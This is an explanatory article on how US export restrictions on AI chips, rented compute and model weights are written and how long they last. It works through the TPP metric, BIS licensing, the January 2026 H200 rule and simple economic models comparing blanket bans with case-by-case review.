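# How Long Restrictions on AI Chip, Compute and Model Exports Last Under Blanket and Case-by-Case Terms

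## What is restricted and who agrees to restrict it

Export restrictions on artificial intelligence limit who abroad may buy advanced AI chips, rent large amounts of computing power, use the strongest AI models or hold copies of them. The United States has written most of these restrictions, mainly because American companies design the leading chips, and China has been the main target. The current series began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. When it widened the controls a year later, BIS (2023) argued that China could use such chips to train AI models that would improve its weapons and surveillance systems.

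Blanket restrictions forbid a whole class of exports, while case-by-case restrictions let officials decide each sale on its facts. Which kind lasts longer depends partly on what is being exported, because a supplier can take back some things but not others.

### Chips, rented computing power and models

Once a chip reaches its buyer, the supplier has very little control over it. Before delivery, US officials can revoke a license without notice and order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded, under *Part 750* of the BIS export regulations, which covers licensing. After delivery, the seller can withhold further orders and prosecutors can pursue companies within their jurisdiction, but the chips keep working. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in meters, or with locks that stop a chip lacking a valid permit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes on-chip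 metering as still in need of research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development followed by another four years before enough chips carry it. For now, a government can correct a mistaken refusal by approving the sale later, but it can do little about a mistaken approval once the chips are delivered.

When a customer abroad rents chips in a data center instead of buying them, the chips stay with their owner, who can close the account at any time. The owner can't take back what the customer has already made, such as a trained model the customer has downloaded. US chip controls dealt mainly with physical shipments until November 2026, when BIS extended them to data centers anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries on the US arms-embargo list, such as Russia and Iran. According to National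 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad, since an owner who later starts serving such customers must then get authorization from BIS. The rule works only as far as owners obey it, because BIS can't switch the machines off.

Models reach foreign users in two ways. A developer can offer a model as a service, running it on its own servers and answering requests over a network. It can then cut off a user at any time, though the user keeps the text and code already received. Or the developer can hand over the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer, and copying them costs almost nothing. This makes weights harder than chips for a government to restrict after it has allowed their export, since a chip sits in one place and eventually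 wears out. In its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS placed an export control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers do not publish them. The November 2026 rule removed that control (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

A buyer who can't get one of these things can often try another. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists some advanced chips under license, computing power from third parties, and open-source technology among the things still open to China.

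### The forms restraint takes

The most common form of restriction is a rule that one government sets and can change alone, sometimes very quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for example, allows BIS to tighten or loosen US export rules without first giving notice or inviting comment. These rules can also apply abroad. US controls cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan may need a US license.

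A government can also bargain over the terms of particular sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, could ship its H200 chip to approved customers in China under an arrangement that would give the United States 25 percent. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes how BIS then wrote the easing into its licensing rules.

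Two governments may agree on terms for a single shipment or a whole trading relationship. For a single shipment, US officials who would otherwise deny a license can ask the buyer's government to vouch for how the buyer will use the goods. Broader frameworks include the AI partnership that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. Under the November 2026 rule, advanced chips need a license to go to the Emirates unless the transaction involves only entities that the US government has approved in advance.

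A group of supplier countries can adopt a common policy, as the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have done for rockets and drones. Its guidelines set a "strong presumption of denial" for the systems with the heaviest payloads and longest range, and allow a more flexible case-by-case review for smaller systems and for equipment with other uses (Federal Register, 2021). Each member applies the guidelines through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions, since no central body issues or refuses licenses.

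A company can also restrict its own customers through its terms of service. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models only in countries they list, and they can change their lists without asking anyone. A government may also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 with an order on Anthropic's models.

Most restrictions on AI exports so far are either unilateral, with one government or company acting alone, or bilateral. No treaty on AI chips or model weights is in force. Many agreements have been proposed, including one on chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but when Ansari reviewed the proposals in April 2026, none had moved past the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

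### Measuring a chip

Before anyone can restrict advanced chips, someone has to define "advanced". The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the most multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically perform. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, BIS uses the one that gives the highest TPP, and it adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

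NVIDIA lists the H200, for example, at 1,979 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts performance without it. On the data sheet for the H100, an earlier chip with the same 16-bit figure, NVIDIA notes that specifications are half as high without sparsity. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, which needs no further doubling because the data sheet already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figure, 3,958 teraflops, gives the same TPP.

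The October 2023 rule put a data-center chip in the most tightly controlled category if its TPP was at least 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The category also included chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was 5.92 or more.

TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. The H100 and the H200 have identical TPP, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35, and by NVIDIA's figures it runs one large language model 1.9 times as fast. In its January 2026 chip rule, BIS paired TPP with a limit on memory bandwidth.

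### How a US export license works

An exporter must apply to BIS to send such a chip to a country under controls. Until November 2026, this requirement covered about 40 countries, as well as companies anywhere with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The new rule added five more countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). According to a National Law Review guide, the application describes the item, quantity and value, names the end user and its owners, and explains how the end user will use the goods, usually with contracts and technical documents attached.

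BIS has nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, ask for more information, or send it to other departments, normally Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President.

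On paper, all this takes at most 90 days. But the clock stops while the applicant answers questions or negotiates conditions, while officials check on the buyer, and while they wait for assurances from another government. The committees can also get stuck and leave applications undecided, which has much the same effect as a refusal for a buyer waiting for chips. In January 2024, senior BIS official Eileen Albanese said that disputes over chip licenses since the October 2023 rules had overwhelmed the Operating Committee, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024).

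A license names the parties and the permitted use, caps the quantity and the dollar value, and generally runs for four years. It often carries conditions, which the exporter has to pass on to the buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that other departments had complained that BIS sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard provisions. If BIS later allows the same item to be exported without a license, the regulations also release buyers from the conditions on earlier shipments.

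Every application goes through these steps, but officials do not start from the same place each time. Four standards matter most.

A blanket prohibition allows no case-by-case decisions. The closest equivalent in ordinary BIS licensing is the "policy of denial" in BIS guidance on Crimea and the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine, but even that allows case-by-case review of transactions that the US Treasury has separately authorized.

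Under a presumption of denial, an exporter may apply for a license but should expect a refusal. BIS set this standard in October 2023 for advanced chips going to arms-embargoed countries. For most other countries under the same controls, it set a presumption of approval.

Case-by-case review has no stated lean toward approval or denial. In March 2025, after BIS adopted this standard for space launch vehicles, an agency official said "It's not an automatic approval" but expected many previously refused exports to get through easily, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says* (2025). Exporters rarely file applications they expect to lose, so the standard also affects who applies. BIS predicted about 100 more applications a year for this reason in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*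 (2026), which moved chips like the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. These differences in who applies make approval rates under the two standards hard to compare.

A license exception lets exporters ship without an individual license when the export meets set conditions. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed a single buyer to receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to 1,699 H200s. BIS abolished the exception in November 2026.

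### Three ways to measure durability

Durability can mean how long the written term stays in force, how long officials keep refusing applications, or how long the restricted party goes without the capability. Suppose a government adopts a presumption of denial for a chip and repeals it after five years. Its officials quietly begin approving most applications after two years, and the buyer finds a foreign manufacturer with a comparable chip after eight months, which is usually called backfill. The restriction lasted five years by the first measure, two years by the second and eight months by the third. A buyer can also go without the capability for longer than the rule lasts, for instance if its own government blocks the purchase.

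The US control on model weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, from January 2025 to November 2026, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that contained it. Foreign buyers have mostly lacked access to those weights before, during and after the control because the developers keep them private for commercial reasons.

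## How a restriction is written, from a ban to a single license

The drafters of an export restriction must decide which items it covers, who counts as a restricted buyer, how much may be exported, what the buyer must promise, how officials judge an application, who makes the final decision, and how long the terms last. The table gives typical choices under blanket and case-by-case terms.

| Clause | Blanket prohibition | Case-by-case review |
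|---|---|---|
| Item | Every chip above a set performance | Any chip that could add to the buyer's military strength |
| Destination | Everyone in a country, and every company with a parent there | Any buyer whose ties to the country worry officials |
| Quantity | Zero | Whatever the approved order contains |
| Conditions on the buyer | None, since nobody may buy | Promises about use, security and access |
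| Review standard | No applications | Officials weigh each application |
| Who decides | Whoever writes the rule | Licensing officials and their superiors |
| Duration | Until someone repeals the rule | The life of each license |
| How it changes | A published amendment | Approvals, refusals and revocations, one at a time |

Few rules use only blanket or only case-by-case terms. The rule that BIS issued on January 15, 2026 for chips like the H200 uses both, and at six pages it is short enough to go through clause by clause.

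### The line between chips

An exporter can check a chip's performance against a numerical threshold to see whether it needs a license, but a chip designer can also use the threshold to make a chip that falls below it. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined high processing performance with a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. The interconnect threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of NVIDIA's A100. By early November NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with the interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 altered in the same way.

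A year later BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density as a criterion, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, was then over the 4,800 limit. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of controls began for a chip of its size. It was slow at arithmetic but had faster memory than the H100, and BIS wasn't measuring memory speed at the time. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA directly that it needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

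Twice, a seller exploited a feature that the drafters had left out of the rule. Adding more measures helps, but each one is another limit that designers can try to work around. BIS also tried a "gray zone" below the 2023 threshold, where exporters had to notify officials before shipping chips that stayed within the numerical limits but defeated the rule's purpose.

Drafters can also write a restriction without numerical limits. For many other goods, US officials ask whether an export could upset a region's military balance, according to the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. Engineers can't design a chip to fall just outside that test. However, two officials may apply it differently, and exporters can't tell in advance what the decision will be.

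In the January 2026 rule, BIS returned to numerical limits. A chip qualified for case-by-case review only if its TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, meets both limits. AMD lists its MI325X at 2,610 teraflops on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 20,880, just under the limit. NVIDIA's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, reaches 2,250 teraflops on 16-bit numbers without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 36,000, well over the limit.

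| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Review for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,880 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls under the TPP limit by less than 1 percent, so BIS seems to have chosen the products it wanted to allow and then set the limit to fit them. A tariff that President Trump imposed the day before the rule took effect also suggests this. According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff covers chips in two narrow ranges. The first, which includes the H200, is 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, is 20,800 to 21,100 TPP and 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second.

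The result combined blanket and case-by-case terms. A chip over either limit faced a presumption of denial, however harmless the buyer, but officials had discretion over chips below both limits.

The rule leaves unclear whether new chips qualify for the easing. BIS's summary limits it to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but neither the amended review policy nor the list of required certifications repeats that condition. A company could argue that a chip it designed later, with a TPP of 20,900, also qualified. The quantity cap discourages it from making such a chip only for China, because exports are limited to half of US sales, but no similar provision stops it from selling the chip in both countries.

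### Where the buyer is and who owns it

A company can get around a ban on sales to its country by opening a subsidiary in another. BIS addressed this in 2023 by adding a headquarters test, which extends the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Exporters then have to trace ownership, which is harder than checking a shipping address.

In January 2025 BIS moved part of the test to another section of the regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the older test still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies abroad had by then been buying barred chips, "very likely at scale", and that the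 unclear text had made this legal, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. NVIDIA said its vetting had followed the test all along.

Officials can also have more discretion over destinations. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list of those needing a license after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The government can therefore add countries as smugglers move to them, but one official's decision can also close an exporter's market.

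The January rule applied case-by-case review only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from any third country, for transfers between buyers inside China, for other arms-embargoed countries, and for Chinese-owned companies located elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company could therefore apply for H200s for Shanghai under a more favorable review standard than for its own data center in Malaysia.

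That looks backwards as security policy, since American officials can inspect a Malaysian data center more easily than one in Shanghai, but it makes more sense as a way to collect money. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so chips bound for China had to come to the United States first, where a laboratory tested them and customs collected a 25 percent duty. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes this route. The duty carried out the President's promise that a quarter of the sales would go to the US government.

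### The cap

Under ordinary licensing, BIS generally approves no more than the quantity on the purchase order, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. This limits each sale but not the total, so officials could approve ten separate orders of 50,000 chips without ever deciding whether exporting 500,000 was acceptable.

A fixed cap does control the total. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries 790 million TPP each for the years 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H200s. Officials were to presume approval up to that amount and refuse everything beyond it. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how well the cap would have held. A fixed number tends to come under strain as demand grows, because every buyer who reaches it has a reason to lobby for a higher one. (The 12 million TPP in the November rule on data centers is a different kind of number, since it marks where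 an operator starts to need a license.)

In January 2026 BIS tied the cap to American sales instead. An applicant had to show that the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau would be no more than 50 percent of the TPP of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count ran from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. Because both totals are for the same chip, the cap allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to US customers for domestic use.

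Suppose NVIDIA has shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch. Their total TPP is 15.8 billion, so the cap on shipments to China is half that, 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If NVIDIA has already sent 300,000 to China, it can apply to send 200,000 more. If it then sells another 400,000 at home, the cap rises to 700,000 without any change in the rule or any official deciding that China should have more chips. The cap can never fall, because cumulative sales only go up.

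A cap like this probably stays formally in force longer than a fixed one because growing sales don't force anyone to amend it, but it also restricts less each year. The ratio covers only one model of chip, so it is a poor measure of total computing power. As American buyers move to Blackwell, their H200 purchases slow and the cap grows more slowly, even though the American lead in total computing power may be widening. If they bought many H200s for routine work, the cap would rise quickly.

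Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips like the H200 into China, equal to the computing power of a typical leading American AI company. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* reported this estimate, along with Chinese orders for more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each. NVIDIA had only 700,000 in inventory, so at that point its stock limited sales more than the rule did. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the licenses that followed were understood to allow even fewer chips, up to 100,000 per company.

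### What the seller must certify

The applicant also had to certify that sales to China would not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It had to certify too that the chips for China would not use factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users.

BIS can at least partly check the first promise by comparing order books with delivery dates. But the rule doesn't define a normal lead time, and a company can lengthen its quoted times before it signs. The second promise concerns what a factory would have made otherwise, and only the manufacturer and its customers could guess at that. In the week before BIS released the rule, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was increasing H200 production and that strong demand was pushing up the price of renting H200s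 in cloud data centers. The certification was about whether the extra production displaced other chips for American buyers, and Huang's remarks could support either answer.

BIS reserved the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate". An applicant could still apply without the certifications, but the application went back to the presumption of denial.

### What the buyer must promise, and what a laboratory can test

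Under a blanket prohibition, officials need no promises from buyers. They only have to know who the buyer is, though front companies can make that difficult. Case-by-case review depends on what the buyer will do with the chips, often for years after delivery.

Under the January rule, the applicant had to confirm that the chips were not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party would get remote access to them. It had to obtain the buyer's description of how it screened its own customers, and describe the physical security at the site. If the buyer rented out computing power, the applicant had to list the intended remote users who were in, or had a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It also had to verify that the buyer would get permission from BIS before passing the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone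 not named in the license.

For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include most of its customers, and it would be out of date as soon as a new one signed up. The buyer provides the information and the seller passes it to BIS, and both companies want the sale. Khan expected the government to have trouble enforcing the customer checks against Chinese cloud companies. A rented chip looks the same from outside whether it is recommending videos or simulating a missile, and American inspectors can't enter a Chinese data center without China's agreement.

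Independent testing is much easier to verify because it happens before the chips leave. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States, do the work there, and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It could test a sample that it chose from each batch. It measured TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the chip's package, and certified that none exceeded the figures in the application. BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then lost access to case-by-case review until it found another.

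Laboratory testing would catch a seller who shipped a more powerful chip under an H200 label, but it can't show where the chip goes next. The exporter picks and pays the laboratory, as companies do with their auditors, so a laboratory that fails too many batches may lose business. BIS's power to disqualify laboratories is the main check on this incentive to pass chips.

### Who can say yes

The regulations contain almost every type of review standard, sometimes a few paragraphs apart. India gets a general policy of approval, while officials will generally refuse parts for the F-14 fighter jet, whoever applies. In many of the case-by-case provisions, BIS gives officials a question to answer, such as the one about military balance. The January rule includes no such question. It sets out what an applicant must submit to qualify, then leaves BIS and the other departments to approve or deny the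 application. A company could meet every condition and still be refused, with no stated test for judging the refusal.

Even so, the change helped exporters because refusal had been almost certain before, according to the law firm Fenwick. BIS also specified that if an application met the criteria of more than one policy, the new one applied.

Superiors can influence how officials use their discretion over licenses. BIS wrote the January rule to carry out President Trump's December announcement (Pillsbury, 2026), so licensing officers already knew which answer the President preferred when they decided their first H200 applications. Pressure from above can also tighten controls. BIS (2026) announced its November rule on data centers as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. The law firm WilmerHale took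 this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

To relax a blanket prohibition, a government normally has to publish a change, which opponents in Congress or abroad can see and object to. Under case-by-case review, officials can relax a restriction just by approving more applications, and outsiders may not notice for some time because federal law requires BIS to withhold some licensing information. BIS gave this explanation in 2023 when a commenter asked for fuller statistics. The same confidentiality makes it hard to see when officials tighten a restriction by leaving applications undecided.

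### When the terms start and stop

New restrictions often take effect immediately because a delay gives buyers time to stockpile. When companies asked BIS for longer notice after the October 2022 controls, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on equipment and components. Rules that loosen restrictions can also take effect immediately. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, with no public comment beforehand.

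Most BIS rules have no end date, so they stay in force until somebody changes them, and a restriction can outlive its purpose because no one gets around to repealing it. One exception is a category for newly identified items that the main control list doesn't yet cover. A listing there expires after one calendar year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent category or extends the listing. BIS can extend it for two further years, one at a time, but only if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant group of supplier countries. After three years, a senior official has to find that a further extension serves national security or foreign policy. An expiry date like this makes officials review the restriction, but a useful restriction may lapse because they were busy or because a buyer's government only had to hold out for a year.

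Individual permissions are no more secure than rules. BIS can withdraw both licenses and license exceptions under provisions reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Protective administrative measures*. It can also tighten terms for one company without publishing a rule, by notifying the company in an is-informed letter that it needs a license for specified exports. The November rule added a provision for such letters.

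A government can also suspend a restriction without repealing it. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date to January 10, 2027, again without a request for comment. Exporters can't tell from the rule whether a Chinese affiliate will be off limits next spring.

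## Why suppliers keep or abandon a restriction

A government that restricts exports gives up sales, and it can usually get them back by changing a rule. A restriction therefore lasts only while the government still prefers to refuse them. Economists have worked out when suppliers prefer to refuse, mostly by studying cartels and trade agreements. The small calculations below show much of their reasoning. The numbers are invented, so only their relative sizes matter.

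### Holding back together

Suppose two countries make the same advanced chip, and both would be safer if a third country didn't have it. Each year, each supplier decides whether to sell to that country. While both hold back, each gets 10 a year. If one sells, it gets 16 that year because it has the whole market to itself. The other then starts selling too, and from then on each gets 8 a year.

Breaking the restraint gains a supplier 6 now and costs it 2 in every later year. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much the supplier cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives next year. Let c be the yearly benefit under joint restraint, d the benefit from breaking it and p the yearly benefit after it collapses. Holding back forever is worth c/(1 − δ), and breaking the restraint is worth d + δp/(1 − δ).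 Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

Suppose a government gains 10 a year while all suppliers keep a restriction, 16 in the year it sells while the others hold back, and 8 a year after that, once the others sell too. It does better by holding back if it values next year's benefits at more than 75 percent of this year's, since (16 − 10)/(16 − 8) = 0.75. A government that values them at 90 percent will hold back, and one that values them at 70 percent will sell.

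The discount factor also covers the chance that the restraint will soon stop mattering. Suppose a patient government values next year at 95 percent of this year but sees a one in four chance that the third country will be making its own chips by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so it sells now. The threshold itself depends on the payoffs. If an AI boom raises the gain from selling alone from 16 to 20, the threshold rises to 0.83. If the suppliers instead expect unrestricted sales to leave them with only 4 a year, it falls to 0.5.

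The punishment for cheating doesn't have to last forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the cheater loses the equivalent of 6.2 today from four years of open selling, slightly more than the 6 it gained. According to Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied such limited punishments in 1995 and argued that leaders who can't predict the pressure they will face at home choose shorter punishments and get less cooperation as a result.

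So far, each supplier can see what the other is doing. In a 1984 model by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, the members of a cartel can't. Each member sees only its own sales, and when they drop it can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut prices or customers are just buying less. To discourage cheating, the members go back to competing after any large enough drop, even though sometimes nobody has cheated. Levenstein and Suslow (2010) point out in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that an outside observer can't distinguish such a price war from the end of the cartel.

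Chip suppliers have a similar problem. When restricted chips turn up in China, a government may not know whether an ally approved the sale, failed to catch a smuggler or had nothing to do with it. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that an innocent event looks like cheating and ends the restraint for good, the discount factor in the example has to be at least 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83.

These models treat each year as a fresh start, which fits export restraint badly. When suppliers return to restraint after four years of selling, the buyer still has the chips it bought and the AI models it trained on them. A government that punished an ally by selling to the restricted country would therefore damage its own security for years, so it would probably choose another punishment. This makes the threat to resume sales weaker than calculated.

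### When another supplier would sell

Refusing a sale does little good if the buyer gets the same chip from someone else. Let m be the value of the sale, s the harm that the chip would do in the buyer's hands, and b the chance that another supplier backfills the order. Refusing costs m for certain and avoids, on average, a harm of (1 − b)s. It pays when

(1 − b)s ≥ m

With a harm of 100 and a sale worth 30, refusing is worthwhile as long as b, the chance that another supplier replaces the sale, is at most 0.7. If b is 0.8, refusing avoids an average harm of 20 but gives up a sale worth 30. If the other supplier's chip would do only half the harm, refusing avoids a harm of 50 even when the replacement is certain, which is still more than the sale is worth.

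When two suppliers both fear the harm, their expectations of each other can decide whether they sell. Both refuse if each is sure the other will refuse (b is 0), and both sell if each is sure the other will sell (b is 1), although both would have been better off refusing. The prediction that "they'll only buy it elsewhere" can come true just because the suppliers believe it, and a credible assurance between them can be enough to prevent that.

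Assurances help less with AI chips, because the supplier most likely to replace American companies in China is China's own industry, which has no reason to restrict its sales. For these chips, b depends on how many chips Chinese factories can make and how good they are. Refusals may also speed up that industry's growth by sending it customers. If b starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 a year, it reaches the limit of 0.7 after four years. A government that considered only the current year's sales when it started refusing would not have taken this rise into account.

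Companies weigh the same sale differently because a seller that refuses loses the whole 30, while most of the harm from selling falls on the public. A company that expects to bear 1 percent of the harm would sell even if b were 0. It would refuse only if the law required it to, or if it valued its reputation or its owners' convictions more than the sale.

The cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied show how much outside suppliers can weaken an agreement. Producers of vitamin B6 fixed prices, but Chinese companies outside the cartel raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993. By the first half of 1994 the members had decided that their agreement was no longer viable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to two other cartels. In methionine, an animal feed additive, the large producer Monsanto refused to join, and the cartel soon had little effect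 on prices. In methylglucamine, a chemical intermediate, the two members controlled the whole world market. When prosecutors caught Rhône-Poulenc in a third cartel, it confessed to the methionine scheme in return for leniency but didn't mention the methylglucamine one.

### A ban and a license system compared

The next example, again with invented numbers, compares a blanket prohibition with case-by-case review. Ten buyers each want to place an order worth 5 to the exporting country. Eight of the orders would each cause 2 in harm, and the other two, perhaps for military laboratories, would each cause 20. Selling to all ten buyers would be worth 50 and cause 56 in harm.

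A ban avoids the harm of 56 but gives up the benefit of 50, for a net gain of 6. Licensing officials who never make mistakes refuse only the two dangerous orders, which avoids a harm of 40 and gives up a benefit of 10, for a net gain of 30. But officials do make mistakes, and applicants know more about their customers than officials can find out. If officials wrongly approve each dangerous order with probability q, the net gain from licensing averages 30(1 − q). Licensing does only as well as the ban when q is 0.8, which means officials approve four out of five dangerous orders.

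| Policy | Harm avoided | Sales given up | Net gain | Net gain if sales are worth 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 56 | 50 | 6 | −4 |
| Licensing without mistakes | 40 | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Licensing, q = 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| Licensing, q = 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5.6 |

The last column shows why a ban is fragile. Its gain is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either can eliminate it. The ban is no longer worthwhile once an order is worth more than 5.6, a rise of 12 percent. A government that then repeals it outright also allows the two dangerous orders, even though refusing those would be worthwhile until an order was worth 20. The same rise barely affects the gain from licensing, because licensing already allowed the harmless sales.

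Licensing can instead fail gradually, as officials misjudge a buyer, a company lobbies, or a minister signals which answer he wants. If q starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 a year, the net gain falls from 27 to 6 in seven years without any repeal. A failing ban can therefore be detected by measuring how long the written term stays in force, but for licensing the measure is how long officials keep refusing applications.

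Officials can also err by refusing harmless orders. Each such refusal reduces the net gain by 3, the sale's value less its harm. If they refuse all eight, the net gain falls from 30 to 6, and the license system becomes a ban. A presumption of denial works this way in practice, and it is as vulnerable as a ban to a rise in the value of sales.

The example leaves out smuggling. If military laboratories can buy through front companies, q is high from the start and case-by-case review loses most of its advantage. Buyers can evade a ban too, but officials can enforce it without having to tell honest buyers from fronts.

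### Fixed rules and recognizable lines

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) gives the usual economic account of when lawmakers should decide in advance and when they should leave the decision for later. It defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets it afterward. A speed limit is a rule, and a law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to figure out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think, and the court has to decide each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, since the work of writing them is spread over many cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

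Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from the question of timing. A ban on all chips above a certain performance is a simple export rule, while the formula that capped H200 exports to China at half of American sales is a complicated one.

Kaplow's argument mostly supports case-by-case review for advanced chips. A few sellers handle large and varied orders, and the products change so fast that a carefully drafted threshold may govern few sales before it is out of date. NVIDIA's A800 got around the first threshold within about a month. But a license differs from Kaplow's standard because the decision comes before the shipment. An exporter that applies first doesn't risk a penalty for guessing wrong, but it has to wait for the decision and can't plan production around it in the meantime.

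Kaplow was mainly concerned with the cost of information, so his comparison has little bearing on officials who know the right answer but are under pressure to give another. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a reason to prefer blanket terms in that situation. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he asked why countries at war kept to limits they had never negotiated, such as not using poison gas. Everyone can recognize "no gas" as a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves each side to argue about how much, where and against whom. Once a country has crossed a conspicuous line, it has no obvious place to stop, so both sides have a reason not to cross it.

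By that reasoning, a ban on all AI chips would hold better than a performance threshold, because nobody can explain why the threshold should be a TPP of 4,800 and not 5,000. The January 2026 limit of 21,000 is weaker still, since BIS seems to have fitted it to an AMD chip. A company whose chip scores 22,000 can ask for the same treatment, and officials would struggle to give a principled reason to refuse. But a total ban would also block many harmless sales, which is what makes bans brittle in the arithmetic above.

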